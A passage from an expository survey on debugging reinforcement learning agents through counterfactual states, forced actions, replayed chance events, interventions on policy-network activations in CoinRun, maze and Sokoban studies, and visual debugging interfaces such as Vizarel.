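In 2020, Atrey and colleagues used counterfactual reasoning to test whether saliency maps explain an agent's behaviour. According to *Counterfactual State Explanations for Reinforcement Learning Agents via Generative Deep Learning* (Olson, Khanna and colleagues, 2021), Atrey and colleagues found that the maps alone could lead people to incorrect inferences, and advised against using them as explanations of behaviour. The 2021 paper also cites work from 2018 in which some saliency techniques gave the same results after the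 experimenters had randomised the network's parameters or training labels, so those maps can't reveal anything about what the network learned.

To test an explanation inferred from a saliency map, a practitioner has to use it to predict how the agent will act when the game is changed. If the CoinRun agent is going for the coin, it should still go to the coin when the coin is moved, and Langosco and colleagues found that it generally did not. A saliency map may still be a reasonable way to choose what to change first.

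### Generating a state in which the agent acts differently

Olson and colleagues reverse the procedure by choosing the action first and then searching for a change to the state that produces it. If an agent takes action a in state s, they look for a counterfactual state s′ that differs as little as possible from s but in which the policy chooses a different action, a′. In their example from Space Invaders, a game in which the player shoots at descending enemies, the agent is moving left and shooting. Removing one enemy from the picture makes it move right.

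*Redefining Counterfactual Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) calls this work the first method for generating counterfactuals for such agents. The method produces the new picture with several neural networks trained on recorded game images and the policy's action probabilities for each image.

An encoder compresses the image, and a generator reconstructs it from the compressed version and the action probabilities. If the training rewarded only accurate reconstruction, the generator would ignore the probabilities, because the compressed image contains enough information to reconstruct the original. Olson and colleagues therefore add a discriminator, which is trained to predict the action probabilities from the compressed image, and train the encoder to make those predictions inaccurate. The encoder learns to leave out whatever relates to the choice of action, so the generator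 has to get that information from the probabilities.

To create a counterfactual state, the software adjusts the policy network's internal representation of the image to make a′ more likely. Arbitrary adjustments tend to produce unrealistic images, so another network first maps the representation into a space where small movements correspond to meaningful changes.

The generator learns only an association between pictures and actions, so the practitioner should run the policy on the finished picture to confirm that it chooses a′. The method explains one decision at a time, and Olson and colleagues do not try to explain the long-term effects of following a policy. They intended the pictures for end users deciding whether to accept an agent, and tested them on non-experts.

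The unchanged parts of a generated picture can also be informative. *GANterfactual-RL* (2023) compares this method with a newer one on a flawed Space Invaders agent that cannot see its own laser cannon. In the published examples, neither method moves the cannon, even though the requested action is the opposite of the original one. A practitioner could take this as a hint that the policy ignores the cannon's position, but a generator trained for accurate reconstruction may also neglect an object that covers few pixels.

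### When the edited state could not occur

A policy network returns an action for any input, including one that could never arise. Training does not constrain the network's actions on such inputs, so they may be unrelated to how it behaves in real states.

Gajcin, Rosero and Dusparic (2026), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Decisions in Self-adaptive Systems*, measured how often this happens with a policy that moves bicycles between five stations in a simulated bike-sharing scheme. They generated alternatives to 100 states and checked whether the alternatives obeyed three rules, such as that a station may not hold more bikes than its capacity. Only 82% of the states generated by a version of GANterfactual-RL adapted to numerical data obeyed all three.

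Such a state can mislead a practitioner. Suppose a station has room for 20 bikes and the policy handles every level from 0 to 20 well, but the generator produces a state with 26 bikes in which the policy acts differently. The explanation would then say that the agent would have acted differently with 26 bikes at the station. This is true of the network, but a practitioner might spend an afternoon looking for an overreaction to full stations that never happens.

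Artifacts from editing are a common problem when states are images. An earlier method that Olson and colleagues tried on Atari games filled the images with "snow", and if a policy changes its action on such an image, the snow may be the reason. Pasting in a region from another image can misalign objects.

One remedy is to use only states the agent could reach. RACCER, a family of methods in the library that Gajcin and colleagues built, searches through sequences of actions for a state in which the policy would choose differently. It favors short sequences that the policy is likely to take and that reliably lead to the new state despite randomness. One version searches forward from the present, and another changes the agent's recent actions. All the states RACCER found satisfied the three rules. The searches averaged between 35 and 191 seconds per state, whereas the generator took under a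 millisecond after about 16 hours of training.

For debugging, however, this remedy can exclude the state that matters. No action moves the coin in CoinRun, so a search over actions would never reach a level with the coin in the middle. A generator trained on recordings of the original levels would have seen the coin only at the end. A sensor fault also creates combinations that look impossible, such as a thermometer reading 5 °C higher than the racks it measures. A state is worth testing if it could occur where the policy will be used, even if it never occurred in training.

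### Forcing a different action

Editing a state can show a practitioner why the policy turned left. To learn whether turning right would have been better, the practitioner has to make the agent turn right and see what happens.

*Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents Through Counterfactual Action Outcomes* (Amitai, Septon and Amir, 2023) shows this comparison in one video clip. Its method, COViz, saves the state of a simulated motorway, forces the car to take its second-best action, and then lets the policy drive for the rest of a seven-step clip. It then restores the saved state and records what the policy does without the forced action. In the clip, a red rectangle drifts away from the real car to show where the car would have been after the forced action. Amitai and colleagues designed the clips for laypeople and tested them in two user studies.

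COViz generates an alternative at every step of 200 simulated runs, so it needs a way to choose which pairs to show. It ranks them by

importance = |V(s_p) − V(s_q)|

where s_p and s_q are the states at the end of the real and alternative paths, and V is the agent's own estimate of the return from a state. This becomes a problem if the reward is wrong. An agent trained on clipped rewards values a large treasure no more than a small one, so a pair of paths leading to the two treasures would rank low even though it reveals the fault.

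Amitai and colleagues first tried choosing states by the difference in estimated return between actions. This did not work on the motorway because, in the selected states, the agent had a strong incentive to return to its original path after the forced action, so the two trajectories were almost identical. They point out that one forced action is often negligible or easy to reverse, and suggest forcing a sequence of actions instead. For debugging, they also suggest letting the user choose the alternative action. A practitioner usually has a particular alternative in mind, such as braking before a crash, which may not be the policy's second-best action.

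A practitioner can also force actions to check the agent's estimates. Many agents learn a Q-value for each action, which is the expected return from taking that action and following the policy afterwards. Forcing the action many times and averaging the returns measures the same quantity. If the average is far from the agent's estimate, the estimate is wrong, and any explanation based on it is wrong too.

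A single pair of runs is much weaker evidence. If another driver happens to brake in only one run, the difference in outcome may not be due to the forced action. The practitioner can either average over many runs or keep the other driver's behaviour the same in both runs.

### Replaying an episode with the same chance events

Restarting a simulator's random number generator from the same seed is the usual way to repeat the same random events. This works only if each random number still determines the same event. Once the agent acts differently, the program may draw its numbers in a different order, so the number that determined a gust of wind now determines whether a driver brakes. Giving each kind of event its own sequence of random numbers avoids this.

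Records of real events have no seed, so someone has to infer the chance events from what happened, as in the example of the brake light and its loose contact. Oberst and Sontag (2019), in *Counterfactual Off-Policy Evaluation with Gumbel-Max Structural Causal Models*, show that this is harder than it looks when an action has several possible outcomes. In their example, the probabilities of four outcomes are known exactly, both for the action taken and for an alternative:

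| | Outcome 1 | Outcome 2 | Outcome 3 | Outcome 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Action taken | 25% | 25% | 30% | 20% |
| Alternative action | 0% | 25% | 25% | 50% |

Suppose that outcome 2 happened. What would have happened under the alternative action?

One way to simulate a chance event is to lay the outcomes end to end along the interval from 0 to 1, draw a random number in that interval, and see which outcome it lands on. If the outcomes are in the order 1, 2, 3, 4, outcome 2 occupies the range from 0.25 to 0.5 under the action taken, so the number must have been in that range. Under the alternative action, outcome 3 occupies that range, so it would certainly have occurred. If the order is 1, 2, 4, 3, outcome 4 occupies that range under the alternative action and would certainly have occurred instead.

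Both orders produce exactly the probabilities in the table. Collecting more data cannot show which order is right, because no case records the outcomes of both actions under the same chance events. Choosing between them requires an assumption about how the outcomes arise. In a simulator, the code fixes this assumption. If the simulator draws outcomes by the method above, the result of a replay with the same seed depends on the order in which the programmer listed them. An agent built on a language model draws its words from a list of probabilities, so replaying its runs raises the same problem.

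The answer from the first order is strange. The alternative action makes outcome 3 less likely and leaves the probability of outcome 2 unchanged, yet it supposedly turns outcome 2 into outcome 3. Oberst and Sontag rule this out with a condition they call counterfactual stability. If outcome i happened under probabilities p, a change to probabilities p′ can produce outcome j instead only if

p′_j / p_j > p′_i / p_i

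In the example, the ratio is 1 for outcome 2, about 0.83 for outcome 3 and 2.5 for outcome 4. The result could therefore have stayed at 2 or changed to 4, but not to 3.

The Gumbel-max model satisfies this condition. It gives each outcome j its own random number, g_j = −log(−log u_j), where u_j is drawn evenly from between 0 and 1. A number produced this way follows what statisticians call a Gumbel distribution. The outcome that happens is the one with the largest value of

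log p_j + g_j

which reproduces the required probabilities exactly. To compute a counterfactual, the software draws many sets of these numbers and keeps those in which the observed outcome wins. It then replaces p with p′, leaves the random numbers alone and sees which outcome wins now. In the example above, the result stays at outcome 2 in about 77% of cases and changes to outcome 4 in the other 23%.

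That is a third answer from the same table. Oberst and Sontag consider the model realistic in some settings but say that no data can distinguish it from other mechanisms with the same probabilities. The choice of mechanism affects how the difference in return between two policies is divided among episodes, and so which episodes a practitioner would pick to inspect, but it does not affect the average difference over all episodes.

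### A replay that exposed a bad model

Oberst and Sontag demonstrate this kind of inspection on simulated patients with sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. The simulator tracks four vital signs, including glucose, and allows three treatments. A patient goes home when all four signs are normal and treatment has stopped, and dies if at least three signs are abnormal at once. One patient in five has diabetes, which makes glucose fluctuate more.

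The researchers recorded 1,000 patients treated by a competent policy that stood in for the physician. They removed glucose and diabetes from the records and used the remaining data to learn a model of the patients and a new treatment policy. The new policy scored higher than the physician on two standard methods of estimating performance from existing records, but it did much worse in fresh simulations.

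Replaying all the patients with the Gumbel-max model gave a similarly optimistic average, but the individual replays were more useful. In about 10% of cases, the patient had died and the model predicted that they would most likely have gone home under the new policy. A doctor can check each prediction against the patient's chart. In the published example, the new policy would have stopped treatment while the patient's glucose was dangerously low. The model had no glucose readings and had learned that patients usually go home when the other three signs are normal and treatment stops.

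The replay was therefore wrong about what would have happened to this patient, but it helped because it turned a hidden assumption of the model into a specific claim that an expert could recognise as false. But the expert would need information the model lacked. If nobody had measured the patient's glucose, the replay would have looked like evidence for the new policy.

### AXIS: a language model that queries a simulator

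With several agents, there are many more things to change, because each agent reacts to the others. *Counterfactual Effect Decomposition in Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making* addresses part of this problem by dividing the effect of one past action among the agents and state variables that passed it on, but the practitioner still has to decide which action to ask about.

*Integrating Counterfactual Simulations with Language Models for Explaining Multi-Agent Behaviour* (Gyevnár, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) presents AXIS, a system in which a language model chooses which experiments to run to answer questions about simulated traffic, such as "Why did vehicle 0 change lanes left?" The language model receives a text description of the scene and can send the simulator four commands. These add a vehicle, remove one, simulate what would have happened if a vehicle had performed a different manoeuvre,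 or look up what a vehicle was doing at a given time.

After each result, the language model writes a provisional explanation and chooses what to try next, for up to ten rounds. In the question about vehicle 0, removing vehicle 1 leaves vehicle 0 in its lane. Forcing vehicle 0 to stay in its lane with vehicle 1 present makes the drive less safe and less efficient. Vehicle 2 was giving way, so the language model rules it out as a cause. The final answer is that vehicle 1 had moved into vehicle 0's path and would have slowed it down.

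AXIS forces whole manoeuvres, such as a lane change, so the vehicle is less likely to undo the change immediately than in COViz. Without the simulations, GPT-4.1 reversed vehicle 1's role in its explanation, claiming that vehicle 1 had moved ahead and created space for vehicle 0.

Gyevnár and colleagues tested AXIS without human participants, using five language models on ten traffic scenarios with up to three questions about each. Another language model, Claude 3.5, compared each explanation with one written by experts and scored its correctness from 1 to 5. Claude also used the explanation to pick the vehicle's goal and its next action from four options. Each pair of figures below gives the result for the language model alone and then with AXIS.

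| Language model | Correctness (1 to 5) | Goal predicted | Next action predicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 3.00 → 3.23 | 59% → 73% | 59% → 73% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 2.64 → 3.18 | 50% → 73% | 59% → 45% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 3.14 → 3.59 | 45% → 64% | 27% → 64% |
| o4-mini | 3.59 → 4.23 | 55% → 68% | 59% → 55% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 3.73 → 4.00 | 50% → 50% | 59% → 50% |
| No explanation | – | 56% | 53% |

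Correctness rose for every model, but the comparison favours AXIS. AXIS was scored on the round the judge rated highest for correctness and preference combined, out of about five in a typical run, while the language model alone got one attempt. Picking the best of several noisy scores raises the result even if the rounds are equally good, and a user would have no judge to pick the round.

This problem affects the judge's predictions less, because Gyevnár and colleagues did not use them to select the round. Goal predictions improved for four of the five models. Next-action predictions improved for two and got worse for three, and for two of those three they were worse than with no explanation. The percentages are consistent with 22 questions per model, in which case GPT-4.1's 14-point gain comes from three questions.

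AXIS was weakest in scenarios with irrational or hidden vehicles, where a practitioner would need it most. In two scenarios, the language models mostly failed to account for another vehicle's irrational behaviour. They seemed to treat all drivers as rational, so they never tried forcing a vehicle to act irrationally. In three scenarios with hidden vehicles, the models' input mentioned that such vehicles might exist, but the models either missed their influence or treated every other vehicle as hidden. Newer language models may do better, but debugging often starts with an agent behaving strangely, and an explainer that treats all behaviour as normal will not propose the experiment that reveals the fault.

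The vehicles in these tests also chose their actions with conventional planning algorithms rather than trained neural networks. AXIS needs only a simulator in which it can override an agent's actions, so it should work with a learned policy too, but this evaluation did not include one.

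## Intervening inside the policy network

Editing a state changes the policy network's input, and forcing an action changes its output. A practitioner who has the network's weights can also change quantities inside the network to find out which one carries the information that leads to an action.

### Why reading a feature is not enough

A network computes its output in layers. The numbers a layer produces for a given input are its activations, which we can treat as a vector h. In networks that process images, the activations form a stack of grids called channels, each roughly following the layout of the picture. Information such as "there is an enemy on the left" may be encoded in one channel or in a direction v, a weighted combination of many activations.

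The usual way to look for such information is to train a probe, a simple model that predicts the feature from the activations. An accurate probe shows that the layer contains the information, but not that the later layers use it. Suppose the cooling agent's network has a layer with just two activations. The first, h₁, holds the thermometer reading, the second, h₂, holds the outdoor temperature, and the rest of the network computes

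fan power = 2h₁ + 0h₂

A probe for the outdoor temperature would be perfectly accurate, but changing h₂ would not affect the fans. A probe for the rack temperature could mislead for a different reason. Racks run warmer on hot days, so both activations help predict their temperature, and the probe might weight them equally. Moving the activations one unit in the probe's direction would then raise the fan power by only 1.41, compared with 2 for raising h₁ alone by one unit, because part of the change goes to h₂, which has no effect on the fans.

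Trained language models have the same problem. *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment* (2026) reports that probes pick up directions that predict a concept but have little causal effect. Restricting the probes to directions with large effects on later layers made them much better for changing the model's behaviour and hardly worse at detecting the concept. According to *Pretty Linear Liars* (2026), probes trained without regularisation, a penalty that discourages large weights, favour features that interventions do not confirm.

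To test whether the policy uses a feature, the practitioner changes the activations while the policy runs and measures what happens to its behaviour:

- h′ = h + αv adds the feature with strength α.
- h′ = h − (v·h / v·v) v removes it.

A feature is sufficient for a behaviour if adding it produces the behaviour, and necessary if removing it stops the behaviour. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) applies both tests to a language model, adding features to the version from before reinforcement learning and removing them from the version after it. A third option is to replace the activations with those from another run, which avoids having to choose how strongly to intervene.

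### Tracing failures in CoinRun

In *Understanding RL Vision* (2020), Hilton, Cammarata and colleagues built an interactive interface for a CoinRun agent. The agent's network receives one small image at a time and outputs a probability for each action and an estimate of the return, which in CoinRun is roughly the probability of reaching the coin.

The interface uses the third of the network's five convolutional layers. The software scales the layer's activations up from zero to their actual values and records how much each one contributes to the change in the estimate. It then combines the channels into a few features. The researchers looked at the game images that activated each feature most strongly and gave the features names such as "coin", "buzzsaw obstacle" and "enemy moving left". The user can play back a run and see which objects raised or lowered the estimate at each step.

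The agent failed about one level in 200. Hilton and colleagues say they could usually work out why, and describe three cases they picked. In one, a moving enemy briefly hid a buzzsaw while the agent was in mid-air, and the agent drifted into it. In another, the agent pressed "down" to delay a jump, which made it step off a box onto an enemy. In the third, the platform where it was about to land dropped out of view, and the agent fell short. The first and last cases point to the network's lack of memory, since it chooses each action from the current image alone. Giving it several recent images would be an obvious thing to try.

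The researchers also searched for steps where the outcome was much better or worse than the network had estimated. They found two cases of what they call hallucination. In one, a yellow-brown shape in the background activated the coin feature, and the estimate rose from 95% to 98% for a single step. In the other, the agent itself activated the buzzsaw feature while crouching against a mottled background, which lowered the estimate from 94% to 85%. Neither error lasted long enough to affect the agent's behaviour, so nobody watching the game would have noticed.

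To check the labels, Hilton and colleagues used the removal formula above to edit the next layer's weights, so that each edited version of the network ignored one feature. They ran each version on 10,000 levels and recorded which object caused each failure.

| Version | Buzzsaw | Enemy moving left | Enemy moving right | Several or other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original network | 0.37% | 0.16% | 0.12% | 0.08% |
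| Buzzsaw feature removed | 12.76% | 0.16% | 0.08% | 0.05% |
| Left-moving enemy feature removed | 0.36% | 4.69% | 0.97% | 0.07% |
| Original network, invisible buzzsaws | 32.20% | 0.05% | 0.05% | 0.05% |

The buzzsaw edit made failures involving buzzsaws about 34 times as common and did not increase the other kinds. The edit for left-moving enemies was less precise, because it also raised failures involving right-moving enemies from about 12 to 97 in 10,000 levels. Hilton and colleagues point out that enemies can change direction, which may account for this.

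The last row comes from editing the game rather than the network, and gives the total effect of not seeing buzzsaws. Removing the feature produced only about 39% of that effect. The researchers repeated the procedure but couldn't get beyond about 50% without harming the agent's other abilities, so the network must have other ways of detecting buzzsaws. Someone who tested only the feature would have underestimated how much the policy depends on seeing buzzsaws.

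These edits confirm what the features detect, but they do not test the explanations of the three failures. To test the first explanation, for example, someone would have to keep the buzzsaw visible and rerun the jump. The contributions shown in the interface also need careful interpretation, because two networks can perform almost identically on ordinary levels but show different contributions. If the estimate should rise by 2 percentage points when the coin and the wall at the end of a level come into view, one network could add 1 point for each, while another could add 3 for the coin and subtract 1 for the wall.

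The method also worked worst on the policies that most needed debugging. Agents that Hilton and colleagues trained on only 100 levels finished 62% to 64% of new levels, and two researchers judged on average about 20% of those agents' features interpretable. Agents trained on 100,000 levels finished 99% of new levels, and the average rating rose to about 84%. The ratings were subjective and not fully blind, but the difference is large. Hilton and colleagues had also designed the network to be easier to interpret. They say that using 5 convolutional layers rather than 12 seemed to matter most, because it concentrated the recognisable objects in one layer.

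### Redirecting an agent in a maze

Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, studied a larger network that Langosco and colleagues had trained to find cheese that was always in the top-right corner of a maze. When the cheese is elsewhere, the agent sometimes goes to it and sometimes heads for the corner, which is another case of goal misgeneralisation.

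Mini and colleagues inspected the 128 channels of a layer about halfway through the network and found 11 that seemed to track the cheese. They tested this by replacing those channels' activations with activations from other mazes. If the channels carry only the location of the cheese, the replacement should affect the agent's action only when the cheese is in a different place in the other maze. At the squares where the route to the cheese splits from the route to the corner, the agent's most likely action changed in 40% of 200 mazes when the location differed and in 11% when it was the same. The channels affect the action mainly through the location of the cheese, but they also carry other information.

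Setting one of the layer's 32,768 activations to a large positive value often made the agent walk to the corresponding part of the maze and ignore the real cheese. The effect was measured as the geometric mean of the probabilities of the correct move at each step along the direct path to the target. On medium-sized mazes, this was 0.647 with one edited channel and 0.695 with all 11. At 0.647 per step, an agent would complete a ten-step path without deviating only about 1% of the time, although it might still arrive after a detour.

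Putting real cheese at the target worked better than any edit to the activations. As with the buzzsaws, this shows that the network has other routes for the same information. The edits were also less effective for targets far from the path to the top-right corner, so they did not remove the agent's tendency to go there.

The same study shows why a practitioner should try an intervention in both directions. Mini and colleagues computed a "cheese vector" by subtracting the activations for a maze without cheese from those for the same maze with cheese. Subtracting this vector during a run made the agent much less likely to go for the cheese, but adding it had no effect. A vector for the top-right corner had an effect when added but not when subtracted. Anyone who had tried only the ineffective direction for either vector would have wrongly concluded that the vector did not matter.

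### Changing a plan before the agent acts

In the puzzle game Sokoban, the player pushes boxes onto targets but cannot pull them, so one careless push can make a level unsolvable. A practitioner who sees a box stuck in a corner would like to know whether the agent had a bad plan or no plan. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) looked for plans inside a network that has memory but no built-in model of the game.

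Researchers trained probes to predict, for each square, whether the agent would later step onto it and from which direction, and whether the agent would push a box off it and which way. The probes did far better with the network's activations than with the raw board, which suggests that the network had worked out the moves itself. Drawn as arrows on the board, the predictions usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets. The routes improved when the agent had to wait for a few steps before moving.

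Bush and colleagues then tested whether the agent follows these plans. They designed levels with a short route and a long one, where the agent normally takes the short one. During the run, they added the probe's direction for "never" to the squares on the short route and the direction for the appropriate move at the start of the long route. They counted the intervention as a success if the agent solved the level by the long route. The table gives the success rates over 200 levels of each type, with random directions of a similar size for comparison.

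| Layer edited | Agent's route: probe | Agent's route: random | Box's route: probe | Box's route: random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The random directions were surprisingly effective at changing the agent's route. In the third layer, they succeeded in 27.8% of the levels on average, with a standard deviation of 37.9 percentage points over five attempts, so at least one random direction must have worked in more than 60% of the levels. When there are only two routes, perhaps almost any disturbance on the short one can send the agent down the other. The strongest evidence comes from the third-layer interventions that changed the box's route, which random directions almost never did.

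In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) studied a similar network and found that they could read the plan from individual channels without a probe. They examined all 96 channels by hand and classed 59 as holding the planned path. Erasing what these channels had stored from the previous step reduced the share of levels solved by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% for the other 37 channels. Part of this difference comes from erasing more channels, but erasing a random 37 of the path channels still caused a 41.3% drop.

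They also edited the activations to change the action the agent was about to take, and measured how often this worked in 10,000 steps. Editing the channels for the boxes' paths worked 86.3% of the time, slightly more than the 82.5% for editing with a probe. For the agent's own path, editing the channels worked 53.2% of the time, compared with 20.7% for the probe. Taufeeque and colleagues think the probes scored lower because they put weight on channels that merely correlate with the plan, as in the cooling example.

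The highest score, 99.7%, came from intervening on channels that hold the next action just before the network outputs it. This result is the least informative for debugging, because changing those channels amounts to forcing the action. An intervention further from the output is less likely to succeed but gives better evidence of where the action came from.

The network extends its plans square by square. It had learned to play on 10 × 10 boards but failed on a winding 16 × 16 level. One diagnosis was that long plans faded before they were complete, which predicted that strengthening the weights that extend a path would help. When Taufeeque and colleagues multiplied those weights by 1.2, the network solved that level and similar ones up to 25 × 25. With a factor of 1.4, it solved a 40 × 40 level. These results support the diagnosis, but the researchers also had to replace the network's final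 layers to run it on larger boards.

### When a test gives the wrong answer

An intervention may fail because the practitioner chose the wrong direction. Poupart, Beynier and Maudet (2026), in *Policy Gradient Steering*, show this in a small grid with an upper and a lower route to the goal. A common method averages the activations from runs along each route and uses the difference between the two averages as the direction. But at the fork, the agent sees the same thing whichever route it goes on to take, and this network has no memory, so its activations are identical and the difference is zero. Any difference must come from later squares, where it reflects the route the agent has already taken.

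Without intervention, the agent took the upper route 43% of the time. Three methods based on such contrasts, including one that *Contrastive Conceptor Activation Steering (COAST)* (2026) introduced for robots, produced figures between 41% and 49%, while a random direction gave 45%. Poupart and colleagues instead compute

v = average of (G_t − b) ∇_h log π(a_t | o_t)

where G_t is the return under a temporary reward for taking the desired route, b is a baseline for that return, and the gradient gives the change in activations that would make the chosen action a_t more likely after the observation o_t. Adding this direction raised the share of upper routes to 82%.

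A practitioner who had tried only the contrasts might have concluded that nothing in those layers affected the choice. However, the successful direction does not explain why the agent originally preferred the lower route. The method searches for any direction that changes the action, so it can find one that the policy never uses in normal operation.

Redundancy can also hide a cause. If a network brakes when either of two channels detects an obstacle, removing either one alone has no effect, so the practitioner may conclude that neither matters. *Can Neural Networks Learn by Experimenting on Themselves?* (2026) cites evidence that ranking components one at a time can miss those whose importance depends on others. Removing channels in pairs helps, but even 128 channels give 8,128 pairs to test.

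How often a feature is active is also a poor guide to its importance. *Prism* (2026) describes Go agents whose networks assign each position to one of a set of learned concepts before choosing a move. Overriding the assigned concept changed the move in 69.4% of 2,500 tests. The most common concept applied to 33.0% of positions, but replacing the agent's moves in those positions with random ones lowered its win rate by only 9.4 percentage points. Doing the same for a concept that applied to 15.4% of positions lowered it by 48.2 points.

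Large edits may also create activations that never occur in normal play, just as an edited state may be impossible in the environment. The review *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) warns that the effects of steering depend heavily on the layer and strength, and that an edit can accidentally activate a correlated feature. Practitioners can reduce these risks by copying activations from a real run, as Mini and colleagues did, and by measuring behaviour that the edit should not affect.

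### What access to the network adds

Changing the environment, for example by making the buzzsaws invisible or moving the cheese, measures how much the policy depends on an object through all routes in the network. Editing a feature inside the network measures how much of that dependence passes through one route. For many repairs, such as adding more varied training levels, knowing the total dependence is enough, and a practitioner can measure it without knowing anything about the network's layers.

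Internal access is more useful when the behaviour has not happened yet or leaves no visible trace. The Sokoban probes can reveal a bad plan before the agent pushes the box, and the CoinRun interface revealed errors that never affected a move. But finding a feature does not guarantee that anyone can use it to fix errors. *Interpretability without actionability* (2026) reports that such methods could not correct a language model's errors despite its nearly perfect internal representations.

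Larger networks require more preparation because one activation often mixes several features. *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (2026) applies sparse autoencoders to robots that follow written instructions. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites each activation vector as a combination of a few directions from a large learned set, where each direction ideally corresponds to a separate feature. The researchers fix a feature at a large value during a run to test whether the policy uses it. *Steering Multirobot Behavior via Closed-Loop Affine Activation Editing* (2026) trains another policy to adjust a few such features while a team of robots moves. The original policy did not directly represent avoiding cameras, so the researchers selected features related to sideways motion, speed and clearance instead.

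These interventions require access to the weights, a way to pause the computation between layers, and considerable skill in choosing what to edit. Taufeeque and colleagues examined all 96 channels of their Sokoban network and found no clear pattern in 21. In the CoinRun, maze and Sokoban studies, the researchers who developed the analysis also carried it out. Mini and colleagues came closest to a practitioner's situation because they studied someone else's policy, but they already knew where the cheese had been during training.

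## Showing causes on a screen

In most of the experiments described so far, the people who interpreted the results had also written the software. Practitioners who didn't write it depend on what appears on the screen, and if they misread it, even a correct calculation is of little use to them.

### Displays and the questions they answer

Interfaces for debugging policies combine a few kinds of display, each suited to a different question. The table shows what each display might contain for the cooling agent whose thermometer has started to read 5 °C too high.

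| Question | Display | Example |
|---|---|---|
| What influences what? | Causal graph | Arrows from outdoor temperature and fan power to rack temperature |
| When did the behaviour start? | Timeline tied to a replay | Fan power rising on the day the thermometer began to drift |
| What would have happened otherwise? | Side-by-side outcomes | Rack temperature and energy use with the agent's choice and with less cooling |
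| Where else does the agent do this? | Map of states | A cluster of mild days on which the fans run hard |
| How did the agent rate the alternatives? | Chart of expected reward | A high estimate for strong cooling and a low one for weak cooling |

Causal graphs and side-by-side outcomes show causal claims, which are only as reliable as the method that produced them. Timelines and maps show recorded data, and the viewer must infer the causes. Charts of expected reward usually show the agent's own estimates, which can misrepresent the policy, as the critic's values did in CoinRun.

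### Vizarel's linked views

Vizarel, the 2020 prototype, links its displays so that pointing at something in one changes what appears in the others. In the version that Deshpande and Schneider first described, the user picks an episode and a frame in a control panel, and the plots of states, actions and rewards update to match. For a swinging pendulum, the policy receives the speed of rotation and the sine and cosine of the angle. The user sees these as three curves, along with a picture of the pendulum at the chosen step. If the reward has several parts, such as speed and collision penalties for a car, each part can have its own curve.

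The first version also has a map of stored experience. Many algorithms keep past steps in a replay buffer and draw training examples from it, and the map shows each stored step as a point in two dimensions, with similar steps close together. In the next version, Deshpande, Eysenbach and Schneider (2020), in *Interactive Visualization for Debugging RL*, make points larger where the temporal-difference error is larger. This error measures how much the critic's estimate of the return changes one step later, when the reward is known:

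δ_t = r_t + γV(s_{t+1}) − V(s_t)

If the critic predicts a return of 10, the agent then receives a reward of 1, and the critic values the next state at 6, the error with γ = 0.99 is 1 + 0.99 × 6 − 10 = −3.06.

In this version, the user can draw a loop around a group of points to see how their actions or rewards are distributed. Selecting points also shows the errors along the whole trajectory they came from, and pointing at a step in that trajectory shows a picture of the state.

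In the published walkthrough, a policy controls HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot. The critic's error varies widely, which Deshpande and colleagues take as a sign that the critic overestimates returns. They suggest switching to an algorithm known to reduce this problem. But other faults could produce the same pattern, and where rewards are random, even a perfect critic makes large errors. A practitioner could check the diagnosis by comparing the critic's estimates with the returns from repeated runs. The walkthrough ends before anyone retrains the policy, so it doesn't show whether switching algorithms helps.

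*Towards Interpretable Reinforcement Learning* (Deshpande, 2020), a master's thesis, sizes the points by the critic's error. It rescales the errors so that the largest one in the buffer always appears at the same size, whether the critic is wrong by 0.3 or by 300. The map therefore shows where the errors are worst, but a practitioner can't compare two maps to tell whether a repair has reduced them.

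For games with image states, the thesis builds the map from features that the policy network computes rather than from raw pixels. Two images may then lie close together because the network barely distinguishes them, which would be a useful clue if the difference matters in the game.

The thesis also reports a small survey of people who use reinforcement learning. They rated, from 0 to 10, whether Vizarel would help them identify faults in their algorithms (7.5 on average), identify improvements (7.0) and understand whether the algorithms were working as intended (8.0). They also asked for a way to search the map and for trajectories to appear on it. The results were preliminary, and the thesis doesn't give the number of respondents. The survey set no debugging task, so the ratings measure what people expected of the tool. Deshpande left a comparison for future work, in which people would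 debug prepared test cases with Vizarel or with existing tools.

### How people infer causes from charts

Vizarel relies on its users to draw sound causal conclusions from plots. Experiments with ordinary charts suggest that people draw such conclusions too readily.

In *Illusion of Causality in Visualized Data*, Xiong, Shapiro and colleagues (2019) generated 100 pairs of numbers with a correlation of 0.6. They presented the same data as a bar graph, line graph, scatter plot or short text, and changed only the labels to suit four topics. Each of 136 online participants saw every topic and every format once. Each time, they rated from 0 to 100 how much they agreed with two statements. For breakfast and school grades, the statements were that students who eat breakfast more often tend to have higher grades, and that students would have higher grades if they ate breakfast more often.

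The data supported only the statement about correlation, but participants also agreed strongly with the causal one. Their agreement was highest for the text and the bar graph, which split the data into two groups and gave an average for each, and weaker for the scatter plot, which showed every point. Two further experiments varied grouping and the type of mark separately, and more grouping tended to go with stronger causal impressions. The evidence on marks is harder to use because the abstract reports that dots seemed more causal than bars, while the introduction lists dots among the things that weakened the impression.

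People also bring their own beliefs to a display. In a pilot without charts, 21 participants rated the plausibility of the causal statement about breakfast at 78 out of 100 on average, compared with 28 for the claim that more use of Internet Explorer would lead to more homicides. Researchers therefore need to know what people believed beforehand to measure what a display adds. *Causal Priors and Their Influence on Judgements of Causality in Visualized Data* (2024) first collects judgements about pairs of concepts without charts, then shows charts of the same pairs to 229 other people.

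The way a chart groups data can suggest a cause. *Using Counterfactuals to Improve Causal Inferences from Visualizations* (2024) reports that people tend to assign causal effects to whichever variable a simple bar chart or line graph groups by. If a practitioner groups the brake-light recordings by whether the light is on, a chart of the numbers from the earlier example shows the driver braking in 100% of the frames with the light on and in about 10% of the others. The light seems to have a large effect, although switching it on would not change the driver's behaviour.

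### Does interaction help?

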